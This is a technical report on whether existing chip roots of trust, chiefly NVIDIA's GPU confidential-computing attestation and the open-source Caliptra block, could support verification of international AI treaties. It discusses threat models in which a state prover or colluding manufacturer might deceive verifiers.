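# Building AI Treaty Verification on Existing Hardware Roots of Trust

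## Roots of trust, attestation and what a treaty would need chips to prove

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip whose correct behaviour the rest of the chip relies on. It usually consists of a secret key and fixed code that runs first when the power comes on. The chip can use the key to sign statements, called attestations, about its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. Organisations use attestations to decide whether to trust a machine they cannot inspect. A hospital's system, for instance, might refuse to send patient records to a computer that fails to supply a satisfactory attestation.

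Many chips in AI data centres already contain a root of trust, which interests researchers who study arms control for AI. If two rival states agreed to limit how they train or deploy powerful AI systems, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and the chips might supply some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover is the state or company that has its chips examined and tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it is complying. The verifier is the state or body that checks. In an agreement between two powers, each would probably have to play both roles.

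AI treaty verification focuses on chips because so little else about AI can be checked. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is a physical asset, which makes it easier to control than data or algorithms. A satellite photograph shows the rough scale of a data centre but not what the machines are computing, since the same hardware could be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Reliable evidence of what they are computing has to come from inside the data centre, with the prover's cooperation.

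### One attestation exchange

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general pattern of an attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

A chip gets its attestation key, the private key it signs with, during manufacture. Some factories generate the key on separate equipment and copy it to the chip, which leaves an unencrypted copy that may be protected only by locked doors and limited access. Other chips generate their own key and never release the private half. The factory must still confirm that the public key it records came from the chip, or an attacker could get their own key certified. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU (the type of processor that does most AI work), has keys fused into it at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance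 of AI Compute* (2026).

Next the manufacturer signs a certificate for the chip's public key. The certificate is in effect a promise that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the matching private key exists only inside that chip. Anyone who has the manufacturer's own public key can check the signature.

The chip then goes to a data centre and starts up. In measured boot, each stage of the start-up process measures the next stage before handing over control. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a piece of software so that any change to the software changes the string. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and starts it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating-system kernel and starts that. The device has to keep each hash where the software it describes cannot rewrite it, or a corrupted bootloader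 could erase the evidence of its own corruption. Nothing hashes the read-only code, so somebody has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues reserve the term "root of trust" mostly for components that need this kind of vouching.

The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns them as a report. Without the nonce, an owner could save one good report and keep resending it for years. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer, checks that the manufacturer has not revoked it, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. These normally come from the manufacturer too. NVIDIA runs online services for its own GPUs that supply reference values, provide certificate status and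 verify reports.

A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the measurements after receiving the nonce, but the measurements themselves may be older. The chip may have computed its hashes at boot, weeks earlier, and stored them.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks an approved signature, so if a chip's owner installs altered firmware, it won't run. Measured boot, which a chip can use alongside secure boot, records a hash of the firmware but doesn't block it. If a chip uses only measured boot, altered firmware runs normally, and a verifier can detect it only by requesting a report and comparing the hash with the expected value.

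Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as a prerequisite for any treaty verification on the chip itself. They reason that the firmware and operating system constrain everything the chip does afterwards, so a guarantee about that software could also guarantee that the chip will always keep the records a verifier needs. This gives considerable power to whoever approves the firmware, usually the hardware vendor. If the verifier does not trust the vendor, Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's keys and give the verifier authority to approve firmware.

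The harder requirement is continuity. A bank that is about to send data needs to know the state of a machine now. A treaty verifier needs to know that the agreed firmware was present all year, including the weeks when nobody was asking. Hardware often lets its owner switch secure boot off, and a prover could load the agreed firmware before an expected query and something else after it. Baker and colleagues list several remedies:

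- a firmware update that removes the off switch, which vendors have attempted before, leaving flaws that attackers could exploit
- a counter in the hardware that goes up whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware
- queries at random times that demand a quick answer
- electricity meters outside the chip, as evidence that it has been running continuously

All of these add something to the exchange described above, and the counter would have to exist in the silicon already.

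### Where a chip is and what it has done

A treaty would need chips to prove where they are and how they are being used, and proposals for AI agreements tend to treat these separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reporting of how owners use their computing power, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats location verification and verifiable training as separate mechanisms, each with its own attacks and open questions.

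Location attestation is evidence that a particular chip is within a stated area. Its main use is against hidden data centres. If every registered chip is demonstrably in a declared building, none of them is in a hidden data centre. A verifier has to look for unregistered chips by other means.

Usage attestation is evidence that a prover has reported a chip's computation accurately and completely. Completeness is much harder to check. A prover might truthfully report that 5,000 chips spent March training a permitted model, and say nothing about April. To check the March report, a verifier would confirm that the declared code and data produced the declared model, but for April it would have to show that the chips did no undeclared work. Baker and colleagues make this easier by limiting their scope to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so that a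 verifier can overlook small gaps.

An ordinary attestation report establishes neither claim. The fullest reports come from confidential computing, which runs work inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's other software and its operator. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, such a report is signed and contains measurements of the running workload, such as a hash of its code. It also contains information about the hardware, such as the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier assigned by the manufacturer.

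That list does not include the chip's location. A GPU could move to another country and produce the same report, apart from the nonce. The answer must come from the chip itself, but the prover can forward the verifier's question to wherever the chip is and pass the answer back. A verifier could learn more by timing the reply, but the ordinary exchange does not include timing. The report does show that the chip with a certain serial number exists and that somebody can reach it, which is of some value to a registry.

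The attestation report gives some information about how a chip is used. The workload hash identifies the program in the TEE when the report is made, provided the verifier knows which program gives that hash. It does not show what ran the day before, for how long, or whether the same chip spent the rest of the week on work outside the TEE. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation even more narrowly, as confirming that genuine hardware is running authentic NVIDIA firmware. An owner can therefore conceal a training run without forging anything, by running the job and never requesting a report about it.

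Attestation can still help indirectly. If it establishes that a chip is running agreed firmware, that firmware could log the chip's activity or help determine its location, and the verifier would have a reason to believe the result. The strength of that reason depends on who might be trying to cheat.

### The commercial threat model and the treaty case

A threat model sets out which attackers a system should withstand. The industry's threat model appears in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It typically protects a customer who rents a machine and does not fully trust the company operating it. The aim is to make attacks on the TEE uneconomic for that operator, though the Consortium concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. The model covers malicious software on the host and simple physical attacks, such as plugging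 a device into a port. It excludes long, invasive work on the chip with electron microscopes and interference at the factory when the chip gets its keys. AMD and Intel similarly exclude microscope probing and fault injection (deliberately disturbing a chip to force an error) for their processors, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

According to ANSSI, the customer therefore does not need to trust the cloud provider, as long as the provider does not collude with the manufacturer. The threat model excludes attackers inside the manufacturer or its supply chain, including state-level ones. Even within those limits, ANSSI considers the technology too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

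A treaty removes most of what the customer relies on. The prover, or a company under its authority, owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings for years, and can use a state's laboratories. A draft threat model from MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, separates cloud computing from embedded devices partly because an attacker often has physical possession of an embedded device. By that test, a chip under a treaty belongs with the embedded devices, even though it sits in a data centre.

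Whoever writes the workload also has different incentives under a treaty. A cloud customer wants a true report about the program it wrote, whereas a developer working for the prover may prefer a false one. The TEE's main strength is keeping secrets from outsiders, which protects the prover's trade secrets but also hides information from the verifier.

The chipmaker may also work against the verifier. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort that may include hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users, and several of the security experts they interviewed said this was far from their usual threat models. The attestation exchange has no defence against a manufacturer that cooperates with the prover. The manufacturer could give the prover copies of attestation keys, certify software that imitates a chip, or publish reference values for firmware with a hidden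 function, and the verifier's checks would all succeed. Baker and colleagues propose that prover and verifier create the reference values jointly, by emulating a compliant start-up on equipment that protects both sides' secrets. The hardware itself would need to be examined for backdoors, fear of which has already troubled sales of American chips to China. The maker of American-designed chips would be on the verifier's side when the United States checks China's imported chips, but on the prover's side when China checks America's.

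Treaty-grade hardware must withstand a state that owns the chips and may have their maker's help. Existing components do not appear to meet that standard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that confidential computing already makes some verification possible, but doubts that it would withstand all state-level capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that "governance-grade" TEEs on AI chips still require research and development.

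The standard is a little lower than it sounds, because a treaty can also use inspectors and cameras, which a cloud customer cannot. Baker and colleagues ask only that tampering be impractical to hide, with random inspections to find the traces. This makes physical tampering easier to guard against, but it doesn't help against a colluding manufacturer, because a key copied at the factory leaves no mark on the chip.

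### Why a hurried program would start from existing parts

The case for reuse rests mostly on the chips already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide stock of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New silicon would also take years by most accounts, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that research cannot wait until a government asks for the result. Secure boot and related features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity, and owners can update much of the firmware on an installed chip without changing the hardware. They cannot fix a flaw in the silicon or in the fixed boot code. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have such flaws without a major effort, though they allow that existing ones may turn out to be secure enough. Separate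 monitoring equipment is another option for a program that has to start quickly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to gather raw evidence of computing use without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Somebody would still have to build this equipment and install it in every declared data centre, whereas the roots of trust are already there.

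## Confidential-computing firmware in NVIDIA data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The feature gives each GPU a root of trust, secure boot and the ability to sign attestation reports.

Most of the firmware is secret. NVIDIA publishes overviews, patents and the source code of some drivers, but little about what happens inside the chip. The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced the design together from experiments on an H100 and NVIDIA's documents.

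### How the GPU starts up

Besides the units that do the arithmetic for AI, the GPU contains several small processors that control it. Three of them matter for attestation:

- The Foundation Security Processor is the GPU's internal root of trust. It starts first and checks the firmware that comes next.
- The GPU System Processor runs the firmware that manages the GPU. It also handles the GPU's end of an encrypted connection to the driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU.
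- SEC2, the secure processor, verifies and decrypts data that enters the GPU. According to NVIDIA's patents, it also produces the attestation reports.

At power-on, the Foundation Security Processor runs code from its boot ROM, which nobody can alter after manufacture. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. Some servers also have a Microchip security chip outside the GPU that independently checks the same firmware.

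The driver then sends the Foundation Security Processor a message containing the memory address of the next piece of firmware, its hash and a signature. If the signature is valid, the processor starts the firmware. This firmware then checks and loads a larger program, the resource manager, which runs on the GPU System Processor. NVIDIA signs both the firmware and the resource manager and usually distributes them with its driver, so it can change them by releasing a new driver version.

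Sources differ on SEC2's role in start-up. An NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues said SEC2 starts last, after the GPU System Processor. The Linux kernel documentation gives it no role in the secure boot of Hopper or Blackwell, although the older Ampere generation relied on it. But Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor on Blackwell.

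It is similarly unclear which processor is responsible for the attestation report, since a 2023 NVIDIA talk assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor rather than SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because a user has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but a treaty verifier who wanted to examine the chip for backdoors would need to know which processor can use the signing key.

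### Keys and the protected virtual machine

The key fused into each GPU is its device identity key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that this key never leaves the silicon and that software, firmware and the host computer cannot read it. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives during start-up by combining the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If any of the measured firmware were different, the GPU would derive a different attestation key.

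The GPU's confidential mode also requires a server CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. These technologies create a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server and from its administrators. The NVIDIA driver and the customer's program run inside this virtual machine.

The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret from an eavesdropper even if they record every message (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). They then use it to derive separate keys for the different kinds of traffic between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

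Data travels between the two through a bounce buffer, an ordinary area of memory that the host can read. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it after copying it out. Inside the GPU, most of the memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives 90% of the memory as an example.

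The GPU does not encrypt data in its protected memory region. NVIDIA relies on access controls there because its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside. A state that owns the chips might be willing to destroy a few to attempt such an attack.

### How NVIDIA's attestation service checks a GPU

Verification software normally runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It follows the general pattern of an attestation exchange, and Gu and colleagues traced its steps on the H100. The certificate chain has two certificates from the GPU and three from the driver. The software replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Once the GPU's report has passed the signature and nonce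 checks, the software reads the firmware and driver versions from it and downloads the matching files of reference values from another NVIDIA server. It checks the signatures on those files before comparing the GPU's measurements with the reference values.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked. According to NVIDIA's software release notes (2025), users can also set the marker by hand, so the marker alone is not evidence that a check took place.

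Users can instead send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which verifies it and returns a signed result. Other companies' services may depend on it. Intel's attestation service, for example, handles requests about NVIDIA GPUs by forwarding the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns no result for these requests if NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

A verifier that ran its own software would still rely on NVIDIA's servers for reference values and revocations. Without access to them, it could use saved reference files for firmware it had already approved, but it would not learn if NVIDIA revoked a certificate after discovering a leaked key. An agreement that used the system unchanged would therefore depend on NVIDIA keeping those servers open to both sides.

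NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at the start of a workload, but its release notes recommend regular attestation, and the exchange can be repeated. A verifier could therefore make the repeated, random requests that a treaty needs, if the prover agreed to answer them.

### What the report contains

The raw report from an H100 has 64 records. Each has room for a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A further block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions. After checking the report, NVIDIA's software converts the result into a list of claims that other programs can read. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, they cover:

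- the GPU's model and a unique identifier
- the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash memory
- whether the report's signature is valid and its nonce matches
- whether each certificate chain is valid, expired or revoked
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether secure boot is on
- whether debugging functions are on

The list has no field for location. The closest is an optional field that identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs within a server. This field might help a verifier confirm which GPUs share a machine, but not where that machine is.

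The attestation claims also omit the name or hash of the AI program, the number of operations the GPU has performed, and how long it has been running. The same is true of Blackwell, since NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure and claims as for Hopper.

The "driver" measurements are easy to mistake for measurements of the driver itself. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver, which runs on the CPU.

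To check the driver, a verifier needs a second attestation from the CPU that covers the contents of the virtual machine. The workload hash that ANSSI describes would also have to come from this CPU attestation. A verifier who wants to know what program is using an NVIDIA GPU therefore has to trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections, and physical attacks have exposed attestation keys in servers.

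### Testing the system from outside

Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes the source code of two of the drivers involved, so the team added code to record what those drivers sent to the GPU. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source, but it calls a public encryption library. The team replaced that library with a modified copy to record which keys CUDA used. They compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents to work out what each processor did.

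In one test, the team checked the firewall that should keep the host away from the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. They wrote a program that acted as an attacker on the host and read the whole 16-megabyte address range, which took about 4.2 million reads. About 8% of the reads returned a value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on, and nearly all the rest returned zero.

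That is good evidence that the firewall works. But without NVIDIA's documentation, the team could not tell what the 1,042 exposed registers do, and called on NVIDIA to explain them.

The team also studied six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the paths they could inspect, the important contents generally had encryption or signatures. Some of the information that coordinates the transfers had neither:

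- **Commands to the GPU System Processor.** The contents are encrypted, but the details of the queue are not. An attacker on the host could track the commands and might reorder, repeat or drop them.
- **Memory transfers.** Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so timing can reveal their size.
- **Memory wiping.** When the GPU erases data, the erase commands have signatures but no encryption, and the signal that reports completion has no protection. An attacker could interfere with that signal.

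The path for managing memory shared between the CPU and GPU also left some queue information exposed. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the coordination data and making transfer times harder to interpret.

The leaks matter less under a treaty than they do to a cloud customer, who would worry that the host's operator might learn something about the customer's work. The treaty's prover is the host's operator and already knows what its own chips are doing. Tampering with commands is more concerning, since it might make a GPU do something other than what the attested software requested. Gu and colleagues did not show that such tampering could produce a false attestation report, and none of their findings exposed the GPU's signing keys.

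The parts of the system that the team could not inspect may matter more to a verifier. CUDA and the firmware on all three control processors are closed. Without access to CUDA's code, the team could only infer how the system protects the user's data and programs on their way to the GPU. They also could not explain why SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study leave open which processor produces attestation reports. An attestation would show that a GPU is running NVIDIA's approved firmware, but a verifier would have no independent account of everything that firmware does.

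### Coverage by generation

NVIDIA has lifted the one-GPU limit on confidential computing for Blackwell, so governance papers that describe the technology as limited to one GPU are out of date. Gu and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint that multi-GPU support was disabled on Hopper. As late as August 2025, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per virtual machine in full confidential mode, though it described the restriction as temporary in its release notes.

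| Generation | Largest protected group | Encryption between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Proof of concept only | None established |
| Hopper, confidential mode | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs in one server | No |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Yes |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs in one rack | Yes |

The Ampere entry is based on a forum answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, which describes the Ampere version as a lead-up to Hopper's.

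Hopper's Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but someone who tapped the NVLink connections might be able to read or alter the data on them.

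Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to an answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. A user there later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 and B300 for multi-GPU use in HGX systems, the company's standard design for eight-GPU servers.

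Rubin extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, is in full production. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among these processors.

Attesting so many parts together is harder than attesting one GPU. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system as one of the open problems. Without that binding, an attacker could relay a request to a genuine component elsewhere, or substitute one component for another, and each signature would still be valid.

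A treaty would probably cover training runs that use thousands of GPUs, far more than a rack holds. Those GPUs would be spread across many virtual machines, each with its own attestation, and would have to exchange data over a network. Large training clusters commonly depend on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data directly into and out of GPU memory, but the August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell. Multi-GPU support within a server therefore does not show that a large training run can operate efficiently in confidential mode.

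The coverage does include chips that NVIDIA made for China. American export controls restricted sales of the H100, so NVIDIA offered the H800 and later the H20, both from the Hopper generation. The release notes give the minimum firmware version each needs for confidential computing. An answer in another forum thread, *Does H800 support HCC?*, describes the feature as built into the H800. A verification program might therefore use the same mechanism on some chips in both countries, if their owners installed suitable firmware and had suitable CPUs.

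### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA advertises inference (running a trained AI model) at up to 98% of normal performance with confidential mode on. The company measured this on an HGX B300 system running Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. It tested from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two input lengths.

Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the fourteen combinations reached the advertised 98%. The loss was greater for shorter inputs. It was between 2.0% and 7.5% with about 1,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), and between 1.0% and 3.6% with inputs eight times as long. The time to produce each token increased by at most 8.1%.

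Two things cause most of the slowdown. The driver has to protect each piece of work it sends to the GPU, which adds a delay that affects small pieces most. Data also moves more slowly between the CPU and GPU because both have to encrypt and decrypt it. Attestation doesn't slow individual requests once the work has started.

These figures come from the seller and reflect software that NVIDIA had tuned for confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page cautions that results depend on the workload and configuration. The test did not cover training, where GPUs exchange far more data with one another. A company that had agreed to verification might accept a loss of a few percent, but no one has yet shown that the loss would be that small for the large training runs that would matter most to a treaty.

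The August 2025 release notes list dozens of CUDA functions that do not work in confidential mode, including some that programs use to copy data or measure elapsed time, so owners would have to test their software before switching. The mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing, but a verifier might want that information to establish how a chip was used.

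### What a firmware update could add

NVIDIA currently offers GPU attestation only for systems in confidential mode. To turn this mode on, the owner has to change a setting and reset the GPU, which interrupts running jobs. The server also needs a suitable CPU and operating system, and workloads have to move into a confidential virtual machine. This is a large change for a data centre with tens of thousands of GPUs if a verifier only wants to know which chips are there.

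In the NVIDIA forum thread *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, the user mark-cooper asked whether a GPU could sign a message with its attestation key without entering confidential mode. mark-cooper wanted to use the signature, on a message that included a random value from the caller, to prove that nobody had swapped the GPU. NVIDIA first replied that confidential computing already exists to prevent such swaps, and that all firmware on the GPU must come from NVIDIA. When asked again whether NVIDIA itself could do this without new hardware, its representative answered, "It can in principle."

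The one-line forum answer is weak evidence and gave no design, but it is consistent with what else is known about the chip. The identity key and secure boot are both present whether or not confidential mode is on.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also describes similar attestation, from a hardware root of trust, in several of the company's network chips and its newest NVLink switch. On its BlueField network cards, a caller can send a 32-byte nonce to NVIDIA's management software and receive signed measurements in return. Nertney and Gilson's talk also covered extending GPU-style attestation to "out-of-band" use, in which requests reach a device through a server's management system instead of the software running the main workload. NVIDIA seems to be moving in this direction for its own commercial reasons.

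If NVIDIA released such an update, a verifier could ask any GPU from the Hopper generation onwards to sign a fresh nonce at a random time, without stopping its work. This would help keep a registry of chips up to date. It might also help with proof of location, for which NVIDIA has separate software. The signature would reveal nothing about the workload, and the prover could still relay the request to a chip in another building.

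NVIDIA could probably go further through firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes confidential mode as one of several settings that software can read and change through the Foundation Security Processor. The chip stores one value for the current session and another for future start-ups. A firmware update might prevent owners from turning the mode off, or might add the setting's history to the attestation report. Recording the workload itself would require much more design work. NVIDIA has not said it plans any of these changes, and each would need testing against an owner trying to defeat it.

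An update cannot add circuits, however, so it could not give Hopper the NVLink encryption hardware that Blackwell has.

### What only NVIDIA can change

Outsiders can modify the open-source parts of the driver, but those run on the CPU. The GPU rejects any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, so a treaty organisation could write its own attestation firmware for the H100 but could not run it without NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA also decides what the attestation report contains, which measurements count as approved, and which certificates to revoke. Its licence terms, last revised in September 2026, also cover the software for checking reports.

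Without NVIDIA's help, a verifier can run the checks on its own computers, keep its own copy of the root certificate, and refuse firmware versions it considers unsafe. To collect signatures from GPUs in ordinary use, however, it would need NVIDIA to write and sign new firmware. Unless NVIDIA also opened the code and the relevant hardware documentation to inspection, the verifier would have to accept the company's word for what the firmware does. A rival state may be unwilling to give an American company that much authority.

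## Caliptra, the open-source root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Anyone can read its circuit design and the code that runs on it, so a verifier would not have to take a manufacturer's word for either, whereas it would have to take NVIDIA's word for the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs.

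### What the project supplies and what the chipmaker adds

The project's home page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists a specification, circuit source code, boot ROM and firmware. The circuit source code describes logic that chip-design software can convert into a physical layout. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use or change it for free, though the project asks chipmakers to adopt it unmodified.

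Caliptra is a small block inside a much larger chip. According to the specification, first released by CHIPS Alliance (2024) and later revised, the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. It starts up and builds its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds. After that, its processor mostly waits for requests from the rest of the chip.

The chipmaker has to supply whatever depends on its factory or on the rest of the chip:

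- memory, fuses and a source of electrical noise for random numbers
- the physical layout, including protection against physical attacks
- the factory process that gives each chip its secret and certifies its key
- boot code for the rest of the chip
- a signal that indicates whether debugging is on

A chipmaker could follow the published code exactly and still implement some of this badly. For example, CHIPS Alliance wants the fuses shielded well enough that an attacker would have to destroy the chip to read them, but leaves the shielding to the chipmaker. Caliptra's threat model includes attackers who disturb the chip's power supply or measure its electromagnetic signals, but not those who open the chip's package, which a state laboratory could do.

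### The chain of keys

Each chip has a random secret in its fuses, in encrypted form. When the power comes on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, uses it to derive the first key, and erases the decrypted copy. Software never sees it. Caliptra then derives a series of further keys, following a standard called DICE from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Each key depends on the one before it and on something new:

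| Key | What it adds | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | The chip's secret | The chipmaker |
| Local identity key | Random data from the chip's owner, if any | Device identity key |
| First firmware key | A hash of the first firmware, the debug setting and the owner's firmware-signing key | Local identity key |
| Runtime key | A hash of the main firmware | First firmware key |
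| Attestation key | Other stored measurements | Runtime key |

As in NVIDIA's GPUs, altered firmware leads to a different key, and in Caliptra all the keys below it change too. The new certificates contain the new firmware hash, so a verifier that follows the certificates down from the chipmaker can see which firmware the chip loaded at each stage.

The local identity key provides protection in case a factory secret leaks. After delivery, the owner can burn up to 32 bytes of extra random data into the chip's fuses. Someone who copied the secret at the factory does not have this data, so they cannot derive the local identity key.

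This could help a treaty verifier that suspects the manufacturer of keeping copies of chip secrets. But the owner would be the prover, which might record the extra data and share it with the manufacturer. The verifier would need to supervise the fuse programming and make sure nobody could learn the data. It would also need to confirm that the new key came from the chip being programmed, because anyone with the factory secret could register a forged key.

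### Measurements and signed reports

Caliptra has 32 registers for measurements. Some hold the current measurement of a piece of firmware, while others hold a cumulative one. To update a cumulative register, Caliptra hashes the old value with the new measurement and stores the result. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so it cannot remove an earlier entry. The chip's operator keeps a log of the updates, and a verifier can repeat the hashing to check that the log produces the register's value. The log needs no protection, because any change to it would change the result.

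CHIPS Alliance illustrates this with three versions of Caliptra's firmware. Version B has a known flaw, and A and C are presumed good. Data centres can update this firmware without restarting the machine, so a chip that now runs C might have run B earlier. The verifier sends a nonce, and Caliptra signs it with an attestation key whose certificate includes the cumulative measurement. The verifier checks the certificate chain and replays the log to see whether B ever ran. Even if B was malicious, it could not have erased the record of its own launch.

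However, the record goes back only to the chip's last start from a powered-off state, because the registers lose their contents when they lose power. A prover could run other firmware for a month, switch the machine off, restart it with the agreed firmware, and present a clean log. The log is good evidence about a period of continuous operation, but a verifier would need other evidence, such as frequent queries or electricity meter readings, to show that the period was unbroken.

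### The owner's signature

Secure boot addresses the continuity problem better. Caliptra starts firmware only if the chipmaker has signed it. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's public key, the firmware also needs the owner's signature.

The prover and verifier could agree to use a key the verifier controls in place of the owner's. The prover then could not install different Caliptra firmware, even with the chipmaker's help, and this restriction would hold even when nobody was sending queries. Such a chip would need no new feature to implement Baker and colleagues' idea of giving a verifier authority over firmware.

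The owner's fuses can be set only if the chipmaker included them, which is optional, and they are still blank, because nobody can rewrite a fuse. Without these fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file and includes the key's hash in the certificates. A verifier can then detect a substitute key, but Caliptra does not block it.

The verifier would also want to block older firmware that it once approved but now knows is flawed. Caliptra keeps a counter in fuses and rejects firmware with a lower version number, but a chipmaker can turn this feature off.

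### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 added

CHIPS Alliance dates version 1.0 of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. In version 1, Caliptra works only in passive mode, where the rest of the chip starts itself, hashes each piece of its own firmware before running it, and sends the hashes to Caliptra to store. Caliptra can hold up to eight of these hashes before its own firmware loads. If the chip sends more, it has to disable attestation until the next full restart.

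Version 2.0 added a subsystem that gives Caliptra control over more of the start-up process. It includes a microcontroller for the chipmaker's own firmware, controllers for the fuses and the chip's life cycle, and a connection through which the server can send firmware to the chip. Start-up then has four main steps:

1. Caliptra's ROM checks and starts Caliptra's firmware.
2. Caliptra checks a signed list that describes the firmware for the rest of the chip.
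3. Caliptra checks the microcontroller's firmware and allows it to run.
4. The microcontroller fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

In this mode Caliptra can block firmware as well as record it. But version 2 still supports passive mode, so a verifier could not tell from the version number alone which mode a chip uses.

The 2.1 release, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025, is less relevant to a treaty. It added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on encryption keys, and a system for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives.

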